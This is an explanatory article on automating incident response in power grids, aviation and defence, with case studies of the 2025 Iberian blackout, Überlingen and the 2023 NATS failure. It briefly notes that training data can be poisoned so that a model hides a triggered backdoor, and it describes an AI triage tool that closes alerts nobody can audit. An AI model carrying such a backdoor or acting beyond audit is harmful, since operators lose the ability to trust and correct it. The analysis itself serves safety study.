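# Risks of automating incident response in power grids, transport and defence

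## What is automated incident response, and how much of it is AI?

Automated incident response is the use of equipment or software to deal with an emergency in a technical system, with little or no human involvement in each case. It matters most in critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure endangers life or stops a society from working, such as power grids, transport networks and defence. Responding to an incident involves detecting a fault or an attack, diagnosing it, choosing an action, carrying it out and restoring service. Machines have done parts of this work for more than a century, and some of the newer ones use AI.

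The word "automated" covers three kinds of technology. Fixed-rule automation acts on conditions and thresholds that engineers wrote in advance. A learned model gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. An AI agent plans and carries out several steps with tools, without waiting for approval of each step unless its operator requires it. Most current agents contain a learned model, usually a large language model (software trained on vast amounts of text), but can do more with the model's output than the model can alone.

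Brittleness, deskilling and accountability gaps can each turn a safeguard into a source of risk. Brittleness is sharp rather than gradual failure when conditions fall outside the design assumptions, the range for which engineers built and tested the response. Deskilling is losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work. An accountability gap opens when harm occurs and no person or organisation can fairly or practically be held to account for it. Automation can still be the right choice, because some emergencies, such as a fault on a power line, are over before a person could notice them.

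### One fault, from lightning to restored service

Suppose lightning hits a high-voltage transmission line. The air around an insulator breaks down, and an arc carries current from the wire into the steel tower and the ground. If nothing interrupts the arc, it can damage equipment and lower the voltage across a wide area.

A protective relay, a device at the end of the line, measures the voltage V and the current I continuously and computes their ratio, the impedance:

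Z = V / I

On a healthy line, Z is large. During a fault, the voltage drops and the current surges, so Z falls to roughly the impedance of the wire between the relay and the fault. Longer wire has more impedance, so Z also indicates how far away the fault is. Engineers commonly set the relay to trip (signal a circuit breaker to open) as soon as Z falls below about 80 percent of the whole line's impedance. The remaining 20 percent is a margin for measurement error, so that the relay does not disconnect its own line because of a fault on the next one.

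The breaker usually opens within about a tenth of a second. After a short pause the equipment closes it again, because a lightning arc normally goes out once the current stops. If the arc is gone, customers notice a flicker at most. If the fault is still there, the breaker opens again and stays open.

That is a complete incident response, and it involves no AI and no person. If the line stays out of service, the same sequence starts again in the control room, where it takes minutes or hours. The power that the line carried now flows through neighbouring lines. Somebody has to find out what happened, check whether another line is close to its limit and decide what to do. This slower response is the natural place for learned models and agents. The table sets out what each participant could do, but its entries for learned models and agents are technical possibilities, not common practice.

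| Step | Relay (fixed rule) | Learned model | AI agent | Control-room operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Compares Z with its setting | Picks out unusual readings | Monitors alarms and opens a case | Sees an alarm after the breaker has moved |
| Diagnosis | Estimates the distance to the fault | Classifies the likely cause from past faults | Collects relay records, weather data and maintenance logs, then drafts an explanation | Checks the alarms against knowledge of the grid and phones a field crew |
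| Decision | Applies a choice that engineers made beforehand | Ranks options or predicts their effects | Tries options in a simulator and selects a plan | Chooses, for example, to shift generation or disconnect customers |
| Action | Trips the breaker | Does nothing unless someone connects it to controls | Sends switching commands, if it has access | Sends commands or gives orders by phone |
| Restoration | Signals the breaker to close again | Predicts repair times | Drafts or executes a switching sequence | Re-energises the line once it is safe |

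Several of these possibilities appear in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid that serves about 90 percent of the state's electric load. ERCOT names fault diagnosis as a possible use for decision trees, models that work through a series of if-then questions. For restoring a grid after a blackout, it suggests reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. At the decision step, ERCOT uses a calculation called security-constrained optimal power flow, which looks for a way to run the power plants that stays within the grid's limits even if another piece of equipment fails. The calculation takes so long that ERCOT has to restrict how much it studies in real time, and a learned model might speed it up.

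The stakes change in the action row because breakers and their controls belong to operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment. An AI system with no connection to operational technology can only advise, but the same model with permission to send commands can black out a city.

### Each stage has its own degree of automation

A machine can do one step of a response and leave the next to a person, so it is more informative to ask how automated each step is than whether the whole system is automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Within one system, each stage can have a different degree of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. Detection and diagnosis correspond fairly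 closely to acquiring and analysing information, while restoration goes through all four stages again.

Sheridan and William Verplank had earlier developed a well-known ten-step scale for the decision stage. At the bottom, the computer offers no help. Around the middle, it suggests one option, and a step higher it carries out that option if the person approves. At the next step, the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer goes ahead. Above that, the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards, and at the top it decides everything and ignores the person.

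The collision-avoidance system on airliners shows why it helps to consider the stages separately. It tracks nearby aircraft, calculates whether any two will come too close, and selects an escape manoeuvre, such as a climb, without human input. In most cockpits the pilot then flies that manoeuvre by hand, so the decision is almost fully automatic while the action is almost fully manual. Both this system and the relay on the transmission line follow fixed rules, but the relay is automatic at all four stages.

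Parasuraman and colleagues meant the scheme as a design aid. They wanted designers to ask first how a given degree of automation affects the people involved, and then how reliable the automation is and how harmful a wrong action would be. They put people first because, in their words, automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The scheme does not identify a safe degree of automation; that takes evidence from experiments and accidents. The scheme is also older than nearly all the AI discussed here, but that seems to be a small problem, since it classifies systems by the job they do rather than by the technology they use.

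The scheme shows how much authority AI can have even in the early stages. An article in Utility Dive, a trade publication, gives a hypothetical example of AI that sorts security alerts at an electricity company. A monitoring system flags 10,000 events a day, and the AI passes 500 of them to staff. Most people would call this an advisory tool, since it never operates a breaker. But it has closed 9,500 cases that no person looked at, and the article argues that most utilities could not reconstruct why. If one of those events was the start of an attack, no response would begin. The argument would still hold if the figures were quite different.

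### Who can stop the machine

The stages describe what the machine does, but not what a person can still do about it. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) covers this by distinguishing four modes of oversight for AI in critical infrastructure, and suggests where each one fits.

| Mode | The person's part | Where Sharma and Pursiainen would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | None in the individual decision; the system works within predefined limits and has a fallback | Routine operation, and stabilisation within milliseconds, such as stopping a chain of electrical failures |
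| Human on the loop | Watches, and can interrupt, override or take back control | Predictive maintenance and steady operation |
| Human in the loop | Must approve before the system can proceed | Restoring service and other decisions where an error could do major harm |
| Human in command | Sets goals, safety limits, rules of engagement and thresholds for escalation | Large-scale failures, cyber-warfare and disaster recovery |

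A fallback is the simpler system or manual procedure that takes over when the automated one fails or someone switches it off.

Sharma and Pursiainen regard the distinction between a human "on" the loop and a human "in" the loop as the crucial one. If the person does nothing, a system with a human on the loop acts anyway, while a system with a human in the loop waits. A distracted person therefore lets a wrong action through in the first case and lets the emergency continue in the second. Which arrangement is safer depends on whether a wrong action or a late one does more damage.

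The relay is the grid example of a human out of the loop. In transport, a driverless metro's trains run by themselves while staff in a control centre watch and can halt them, so the staff are on the loop. A defence example would be a combat aircraft whose software finds and tracks a target but cannot fire until the pilot releases the weapon, which puts the pilot in the loop. Dividing a task in this way does not always help the person. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) warns that automation can make the whole system perform worse if it fails to reduce the operator's load or only makes that load more diffuse.

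Human in command differs in kind from the other three modes and can coexist with any of them. The engineers who chose the relay's 80 percent setting command it in this sense, although no person takes part when it trips. Sharma and Pursiainen describe the modes as complementary and expect one installation to switch between them or run several at once.

The two researchers argue for limiting AI by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. Training data can prepare a model for variation with a statistical pattern, such as tomorrow's demand for electricity, but not, they argue, for a real surprise, in which the system may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. They draw this argument from the crisis-management literature rather than from experiments, so tests of AI agents on simulated faults are more direct evidence. They also do not treat people as the safe default, noting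 that under stress human attention narrows and misjudgements become more common.

Their table labels the first mode "fully AI-automated", but in current practice relays and other fixed-rule equipment do most of the millisecond jobs assigned to that mode.

### Where AI advises and where it acts

Automatic actions in the power grid generally follow fixed rules, while machine-learning models forecast, sort and recommend. As far as the public record shows, AI agents with authority over live grid equipment are still limited to research and proposals.

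ERCOT gives the most detailed account from a grid operator. As of August 2025, it was using two machine-learning forecasting tools, one for the charge remaining in the grid's batteries and one for the demand of large flexible consumers. Both forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead, and update every hour. Most of the forecast is an average of several models, with a neural network added for some extreme weather. Staff use the results to spot and analyse problems in the electricity market, so the tools belong to the analysis stage and people make the decisions.

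ERCOT also lists a detector for abnormal market prices among its current uses, though its own description says the tool was still in development. The rule-based check then in use was slow and error-prone, and some problems went unnoticed for more than six months. As in this case, the alternative to a learned model is often a mediocre fixed rule and seldom an alert expert.

For emergencies, ERCOT mostly describes potential uses. It says a language model could interpret the state of the grid and recommend actions such as load shedding (deliberately disconnecting some customers to save the rest of the system). During an outage, the model could also predict when power will return and help prioritise repairs. In both cases, it would assist the people who act.

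Other operators and utilities fit the same pattern. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in which a large grid operator in the eastern United States describes its own trials, concluded that the technology had enormous potential but that realising it would take time. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found that utilities were using AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first, but that uneven results, and results that nobody can audit, were holding back wider use. One expert quoted in the article said few utilities could retrace an AI system's inputs, its actions and the reasons for those actions. New York is auditing its utilities' use of AI, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

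The US government is funding a good deal more, mainly through the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that applies AI to science and energy. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) put the first year's total at 297 projects across all subjects. The grid projects fall into two groups, and a fair number do not involve responding to an incident in progress.

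The planning projects analyse the grid long before anything goes wrong. Arizona State University leads one on a scenario-planning tool, according to ASU News' *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (2026). Brookhaven Lab, a national laboratory in New York State, leads another on foundation models for the grid, which are large models that users can adapt to many tasks. The American Public Power Association describes it as a three-year, $14.2 million project that aims to simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours, chiefly to plan for new demand. Energy Department officials also use AI for analysis, and say it helps them find weak points in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026).

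The operational projects are closer to the work done in control rooms. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) lists real-time support for operators among the things the Genesis Mission funds. In February the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026) described a proposed national AI platform that would support operators in real time, led by the National Laboratory of the Rockies with eight other laboratories taking part. In July PNNL (2026) reported on its own research into real-time analysis and simulation for grid events.

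The National Laboratory of the Rockies has also built a dashboard that uses a locally run AI model to interpret alarms from the grid's control system (Choi, 2026, *Control Room of the Future*). Choi's slides describe the AI as an assistant that guides operators and takes over repetitive tasks. They also list obstacles: the grid obeys physical laws while AI produces probable answers, extreme cases may be missing from the training data, and confidentiality agreements restrict access to much of the useful data.

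The clearest plan for AI that takes action comes from nuclear power. *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026) describes a partnership between Microsoft and the Energy Department that uses AI to automate reactor control at national laboratories. This is a research programme, far from having an AI run a commercial plant through an emergency.

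Most of these accounts come from the bodies that fund or run the projects, which have an incentive to make them sound ambitious. Yet even these accounts mostly describe advice and planning, which is decent evidence that AI rarely acts alone on the grid.

It is less clear how long this will last. ERCOT attributes slow adoption partly to models that nobody can interpret. In 2025 it also considered language models too unreliable for critical applications without expert oversight. Models have improved greatly since then, so that judgement may already be out of date. Better models would not remove ERCOT's other obstacles. Much of its data is incomplete and scattered across departments, few of its staff have training in machine learning, and cybersecurity standards restrict its use of cloud computing.

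Transport has gone further, at least for single vehicles. Sharma and Pursiainen point to autonomous road vehicles and ships that navigate in real time. When a self-driving car brakes for a pedestrian, it detects, decides and acts without human approval, using learned models for much of the process. In network-wide traffic control, by contrast, the systems that separate trains or warn of converging aircraft rely largely on fixed rules, and human controllers handle whatever the rules do not cover.

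In defence, automatic firing came long before modern AI. Once the crew has switched on automatic mode, some naval guns follow fixed rules to detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile without a further order. Machine-learning models came into use mainly as decision support. The US Defense Department's Project Maven, which began in 2017, used them to pick out objects in drone video for human analysts. Armed forces publish much less than grid operators about how much authority such tools have, so it is harder to tell whether a tool only advises or also acts. That distinction may also matter less if an officer with only seconds to decide approves whatever the tool recommends.

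### What older automation can teach about AI

AI seldom acts alone in these systems, so it has caused few accidents to learn from. Most of the accidents on record involve relays, autopilots and rule-based weapons. They are good evidence about the people around an AI system, but weaker evidence about the AI itself.

An operator who has watched a quiet screen for months and then has thirty seconds to take over faces much the same task whether a threshold or a neural network was running the system. Findings about attention, trust and fading skill from simpler automation should therefore apply reasonably well to AI. They could understate the problem, because a language model, unlike a relay, can give a fluent explanation for a wrong recommendation.

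The analogy may not hold for how the software fails. An engineer can look up the relay's setting and work out what besides a fault could push Z below it, such as very heavy load combined with low voltage. Engineers cannot read a learned model's limits off its internal numbers in the same way, so its design assumptions are partly unknown even to its makers. An agent may also take different steps on two identical faults. Learned models are also open to a form of sabotage that has no close counterpart in a simple relay. Sharma and Pursiainen note that an attacker can tamper with the training data so that a model works normally until a hidden trigger sets it off.

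Some of the differences favour AI. An agent can look up records, test an idea in a simulator and change its plan, so it can respond to situations that a fixed rule was not written to handle. An operator can also question it. The history of relays cannot show how often that flexibility helps in a real emergency, or how often it leads to a confident wrong action.

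## When is a human too slow to respond?

A person can decide what to do in an emergency only if the whole response fits into the time available:

t(detect) + t(diagnose) + t(decide) + t(execute) < T

A human is too slow to respond when the alarm, the operator's decision and the switch together take longer than the fault takes to become irreversible. Requiring human approval then guarantees failure. An operator who picks the right switch in two seconds still fails if the alarm came too late or the switch takes half a minute to work. Training and better displays can help operators respond faster, but not within milliseconds.

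The strongest argument for automation is that people are sometimes too slow to respond, and nobody disputes this for a lightning strike on a power line. The harder cases are emergencies that look slow enough for people to handle. On 28 April 2025, control-room staff in Spain had been correcting the grid's voltage by hand all morning. At 12:33 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, in Europe's worst blackout for more than 20 years. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, brought together 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to write the main account, the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

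### How too much voltage can spread

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through the grid. Spain's main transmission lines run at roughly 400 kilovolts (kV). Too much voltage damages equipment, so relays disconnect a power plant when the voltage there passes a limit.

Voltage rises and falls mostly because of reactive power. In an alternating-current grid, some energy flows into and out of the electric and magnetic fields around lines, transformers and motors many times a second. This flow is reactive power. It does no useful work, and engineers measure it in megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr). Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A lightly loaded transmission line supplies more than it absorbs, a shunt reactor (a large coil that operators can connect to the grid) absorbs it, and power plants can do either.

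Many Spanish wind and solar plants were absorbing reactive power that day, which held the voltage down. But under Spanish rules they ran at a fixed power factor (pf), so that their reactive power Q stayed in a constant ratio to their useful output P:

Q = P × tan(arccos(pf))

Plants running at a fixed power factor of 0.98 absorb about 0.2 MVAr of reactive power for each megawatt (MW) they generate. When they cut their output by 500 MW, they also absorb about 100 MVAr less, even if the voltage is already too high. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates this figure for the last minute before the first large disconnection. A plant that disconnects stops absorbing reactive power altogether. The voltage then rises at neighbouring plants until it reaches their relays' limits and they disconnect too. This is a cascade, in which each failure triggers the next.

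### Twenty-two seconds

In the half hour before the blackout, power flows twice began to swing back and forth across the European grid. Operators damped the swings by cutting exports to France and reconnecting lines inside Spain. These steps also raised the voltage. By 12:32:00 the swings had stopped and the voltage was below 420 kV, the usual European ceiling. The table combines the panel's figures with details from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*.

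| Local time | Event | Power lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output; small wind and solar units ramp down or disconnect; net demand on local grids rises, perhaps because rooftop solar panels switch off | About 500 MW from large plants, 208 MW from small units, and 317 MW of extra net demand |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips because of overvoltage | 355 MW |
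| 12:33:16 | Solar plants behind two substations near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants disconnect in five provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe; automatic load shedding begins | Further losses as the cascade spreads |
| 12:33:20 to 12:33:21 | The alternating-current links to Morocco and then France disconnect | |
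| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the system collapses | All remaining supply |

When the two sides lose synchronism, their generators no longer turn in step, and protective equipment has to separate them. The two sides lost synchronism about 22 seconds after the Granada trip.

An operator would have had trouble with every term in the time test. There was little to detect until the first plants had disconnected, because the transmission side of the Granada transformer was at an unremarkable 417.9 kV and the relay that tripped was measuring the lower-voltage side. Diagnosis would have been no easier, since the software that predicts the effects of the next failure typically runs every five, ten or fifteen minutes, according to *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American electricity research institute EPRI. For execution, *The Race between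 Protection and Control* (Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026) assumes that switching in a reactor by hand takes 30 seconds, which alone exceeds the 22 seconds available.

Measured instead from 12:32:00, when the voltage began its final climb, the time available was 79 seconds, enough to connect a reactor if somebody recognised the danger almost at once. That seems a lot to expect, because the climb began inside the normal range, on a morning when the voltage had already risen and fallen many times. Albustami and Taha report that the panel judged manual voltage control too slow for the last 38 seconds.

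### The case for automatic reactors

At 12:32, about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Connecting the rest could have lowered the voltage, but someone had to decide to do so and then do the switching. Operators had disconnected some of those reactors minutes earlier because the voltage had dipped during the swings. The panel recommends that grid operators automate the switching.

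The technology is old and follows fixed rules. A local controller connects a reactor when the voltage gets too high and disconnects it when the voltage gets too low. EPRI notes that the French grid operator has such controls on about half of its equipment of this type. In Sweden in 2022, a seven-second fault triggered 35 automatic switching actions in quick succession, which helped prevent a collapse.

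It is less certain whether automatic reactors would have saved the Iberian grid. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, argued in *The SO presents its report* (2025) that reactors are static devices, unsuited to making up for power plants that fail to adjust continuously. Red Eléctrica has an interest in that view, since its own staff switched the reactors and it blames the plants. But the panel partly agreed, concluding that in the last 38 seconds only continuous control could have limited the voltage, from generators, certain direct-current links or STATCOMs (electronic devices that supply or absorb reactive power within a fraction of a second). Its simulations also showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Automatic reactors would probably have helped most in the minute before Granada, by lowering the voltage from which the cascade started.

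Albustami and colleagues calculated when automatic controls can bring a high voltage back down before relays disconnect power plants. A typical overvoltage relay disconnects its plant only if the voltage stays too high for a set delay, which they varied between zero and one second. They assumed that a STATCOM starts to act after 20 milliseconds and a power plant's own reactive-power setting after 100 milliseconds. In four simulated grids, one of which reproduces the Iberian mechanism, a relay delay of 160 milliseconds or more gave the automatic controls enough time to protect every plant. Within the two seconds simulated, 108 different disturbances led to 1,363 disconnections without those controls and none with them. In one run, the relay reset 28 milliseconds before it would have disconnected its plant.

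The simulated relays reset as soon as the voltage fell below the limit. Many real relays reset only after it falls further, and a gap of just 2 percent between the limit and the reset voltage can change the necessary reserve as much as the relay delay does. The calculation also shows that automation cannot keep a plant connected after a disturbance if its relay acts faster than the quickest control. In that case, engineers have to lower the voltage or change the relay's setting before the disturbance. That applied to some Spanish plants, which disconnected instantly. Others had limits set lower than the rules allowed.

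Spain has since moved towards continuous automatic control. *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* (Acosta, 2026) reports that by late October 2026, Red Eléctrica had enabled 15 gigawatts of renewable plants to help control voltage, 5 gigawatts more than three months earlier. The 15 gigawatts are 46 percent of the capacity that could provide this service.

### Fast enough, but for a different emergency

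Spain and Portugal already had automatic defence plans, and these met the time test. They failed anyway.

The plans dealt mainly with falling frequency. European generators turn in step, producing current with a frequency of 50 cycles a second. If a large power plant fails, demand exceeds supply, so the remaining generators slow down and the frequency drops. Automatic equipment then disconnects blocks of customers until supply and demand match again.

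On 28 April this load shedding started within seconds, and the panel found that it worked as designed. But the underlying problem was high voltage, and by the time the frequency fell far enough to trigger the equipment, plant disconnections were already causing other plants to disconnect. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on lines, which raises the voltage, so EPRI thinks the load shedding may have made matters worse. In the panel's simulations, more inertia (the spinning mass that slows changes in frequency) did not stop the two countries from falling out of step with Europe.

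A quick response can be useless if it was designed for a different emergency. The panel wants defence plans to react to fast changes in voltage as well, but that would cover only one more foreseen emergency.

### Pilots who cannot react at all

The time test works most clearly in fighter aircraft. F-16 pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in another task or unconscious from the force of a turn. Such crashes account for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, a US Air Force laboratory article (Weber, 2024).

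The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter fleet, lists as one design rule that the system should activate only when needed to avoid a collision. The pilot can override it and so is in principle on the loop, but may be unable to act. A pilot who has lost consciousness, for example, cannot detect the danger at all. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in May 2016 an F-16 pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre and the system recovered the aircraft.

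Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated page by the aircraft's manufacturer, gives the highest published count, 12 saves involving 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of such crashes. Both organisations helped to develop the system, and a count of saves leaves out any unnecessary activations. Still, the evidence is better than for most safety equipment, because a diving aircraft with nobody flying it would almost certainly crash.

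Auto GCAS also solves an unusually easy problem. The ground does not move, one manoeuvre is nearly always right, and an unneeded pull-up normally wastes a few seconds. The system follows fixed rules and does not need a learned model. Its record is not evidence that software can be trusted with decisions that have several plausible answers.

### Two instructions at Überlingen

Avoiding another aircraft is harder because its crew is reacting at the same time. The collision-avoidance units on airliners (TCAS) therefore coordinate with each other, so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. This works only if neither crew does the opposite of its instruction.

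On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany, in airspace that a Swiss company, Skyguide, controlled. The recorder data that Learmount and the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives describe give this sequence:

- About 43 seconds before the collision, the Swiss controller told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly, and they began to do so.
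- Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev crew to climb and the 757 crew to descend. The 757 crew switched off the autopilot after about two seconds and descended.
- Another seven seconds later, the controller repeated the order to the Tupolev. Its crew kept descending.
- About eight seconds before the collision, TCAS told the Tupolev crew to climb faster. They ignored this too.

Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. The German investigators concluded that the collision would not have happened if both crews had followed the instructions from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system.

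The controller's order came late, but it might well have worked if the 757 had stayed level. It became deadly because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the 757 crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev crew was not clearly breaking a rule. American regulations told pilots to follow TCAS in a conflict, but the international rules did not cover the point, according to Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*. The investigators criticised that ambiguity, as well as training and safety management at Skyguide, as reported in FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

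There had been a warning in January 2001, when a trainee controller in Japan gave one of two airliners an instruction that contradicted TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. The aircraft, carrying 677 people between them, missed each other by about 35 feet.

In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets worldwide standards for flying, changed its rules. An instruction to climb or descend from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, now takes precedence over an instruction from a controller, as MiGFlug's *Überlingen* explains. Pilots have no time to work out which instruction is right, so the rule tells them in advance which one to follow. TCAS has authority over only one manoeuvre, for less than a minute, and the controller directs the traffic for the rest of the flight.

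A written rule does not always change what people do. In June 2011 the pilots of a business jet in Swiss airspace again obeyed a controller's order to descend against a TCAS warning, and nearly hit an Airbus A319, FlightGlobal reported. Crews find it hard to disregard a calm voice giving a plausible order, even when they have learned to do so.

### Where there is time to think

Relays, automatic reactors, Auto GCAS and TCAS each take a narrow action that engineers understand well enough to choose in advance. The time test justifies automating such actions, but it is a much weaker argument for using AI, since all of these systems follow fixed rules. A language-model agent that needs several seconds to read the alarms and pick a plan would be quicker than an operator but far too slow to do the job of a relay with a delay of 160 milliseconds.

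Speed also stops being a reason to automate once the emergency slows down. Restoring the Iberian grid took until 00:22 the next morning in Portugal and about 04:00 in Spain. Engineers have to begin with power stations that can start without outside electricity, then gradually add customers and other plants while keeping supply and demand in balance. Several attempts failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that the regulator called the recovery "swift and effective" but found that nobody had tested the whole process beforehand and that some of the designated starting stations were unavailable.

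A person with hours available can make these decisions, but the hours before the blackout give reason to doubt that they will make them well. Spanish operators reconnected 11 lines to damp the swings. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) points out that this helped with the swings but worsened the overvoltage. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, including six on a single reactor within three hours. At that pace, staff can hardly study the effect of one action before taking the next. In recorded calls, operators discussed a shortage in the south of plants able to control voltage, and said the market's ranking of plants by price made it harder to get more. EPRI suggests that fast-starting hydroelectric plants could have helped.

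Two power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review, and they have a stake in the dispute with Red Eléctrica over the causes. Red Eléctrica maintains that it "did not fail", according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). Even if the operators acted reasonably, software that could predict the side effects of each switching action would have been useful that morning, and it would have had minutes to run. The reason to use it would be that it predicted those effects better than the operators could, which has to be shown with evidence of its accuracy rather than its speed. Better predictions would still leave open whether the software should only advise or do the switching itself.

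## Why do automated responses fail in situations nobody foresaw?

An automated response usually keeps acting when an emergency falls outside its design assumptions, and it can be completely wrong without giving any sign of it. In Spain and Portugal, load shedding worked as designed, but it was designed for a different kind of emergency. People also do worse in unfamiliar situations, but they can often tell that something is unusual.

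### How conditions escape the design

Engineers write rules for the events they foresee. When something else happens, the software may have no rule for it, or may mistake it for an event that does have a rule. In 2003, for example, friendly aircraft matched the profile that Patriot missile batteries used for incoming missiles. Applying the wrong rule is usually worse than having no rule, because the system immediately takes the wrong action.

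An automated response can fail because of bad data even when its rule is sound. If a fuse blows in the circuit that measures voltage for a protective relay, the reading drops to zero. The relay then calculates an impedance of zero, which looks like a nearby fault, and disconnects a healthy line. Modern relays check for a voltage that vanishes while the current stays normal, but that check covers only a sensor error that somebody anticipated. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software that relied on one faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down.

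Training adjusts a learned model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. The model has no list of conditions, so it produces an output for any input, however unlike the examples. Suppose every example had a voltage between 390 and 420 kilovolts. Given 450, the model still returns an answer in the usual format, but that answer depends largely on incidental details of its training.

Sometimes the system changes after the model is trained, a problem known as drift. A model trained in 2020 to predict a suburb's midday demand from the weather will predict too much once half the roofs have solar panels. Its errors may grow so slowly that operators mistake them for chance. Fixed settings also become outdated. For example, disconnecting a district relieves the grid only if the district still uses more power than its panels produce.

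Engineers guard against such failures with backups. If the primary system fails on one demand in 1,000 and the backup fails independently at the same rate, both fail on about one in a million. But two copies of one program give the same wrong answer to the same input, so if the cause is a software fault, both still fail on one demand in 1,000. British air traffic control's primary and backup systems both failed on the same input on one of the busiest days of the year.

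### One flight plan stops two computers

NATS, the company that runs air traffic control over Britain, uses fixed-rule software to convert airlines' flight plans into data for its controllers. On 28 August 2023 the software received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan was valid. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review* (2024) of the failure, the work of an independent panel, reconstructs what happened next:

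1. Eurocontrol, the organisation that distributes flight plans in Europe, had added extra waypoints (named points along the route). NATS's software therefore had the airline's original plan and a longer version.
2. In the longer version, the software found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace. It then searched for the exit, which also had to appear in the original plan.
3. It rejected two candidates, because Eurocontrol had added both.
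4. It came to DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France. The original plan did contain a DVL, so the software accepted it. But that DVL was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, far back along the route.
5. The aircraft now appeared to leave the UK before entering it. The software treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself, as its designers intended.

The backup took over, received the same flight plan and also stopped, so both systems were down within about 20 seconds. Staff could still enter plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, while the software typically handled 800 an hour at busy times. The table follows the timeline that NATS published after its own investigation.

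| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems stop; controllers still have four hours of stored flight data, which slowly goes out of date |
| 08:59 | Engineers on site try restarting the software |
| 10:12 | Remote fixes have run out, and a specialist agrees to drive in |
| 11:00 | NATS limits traffic to 360 flights an hour |
| 11:47 | The specialist arrives after a delay in traffic; full restarts fail |
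| 12:30 | The limit falls to 60 flights an hour, and the stored data runs out two minutes later |
| 12:39 | NATS calls the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft |
| 12:58 | The manufacturer has the plan moved into a separate queue |
| 13:00 | The limit falls to 30 flights an hour |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | The last restriction ends |

The restarts could not have worked, because a plan stayed at the front of the queue until the software confirmed processing it. The software never confirmed this one, so each reconnection delivered the same plan and caused another shutdown. The error log did not identify the plan. Once NATS phoned the people who had built both the queue and the software, isolating the plan took 19 minutes.

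Nobody was hurt, and the review found no safety incident, but about 300,000 passengers had their flights cancelled. Another 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours, and at least 300,000 more had shorter delays. The panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million.

It is debatable whether nobody foresaw this failure. NATS maintains that it needed a combination of six attributes that would have been extremely difficult to predict, and the software had processed more than 15 million plans without encountering that combination. But the industry knew that more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another, and NATS's own design document specified software that could handle duplicates. The manufacturer found the code more complicated than expected and left that logic out. No test caught the omission, though the panel thought testing should have. NATS seems right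 that nobody could have predicted this particular flight, but nobody needed to predict it to build software that handled duplicates.

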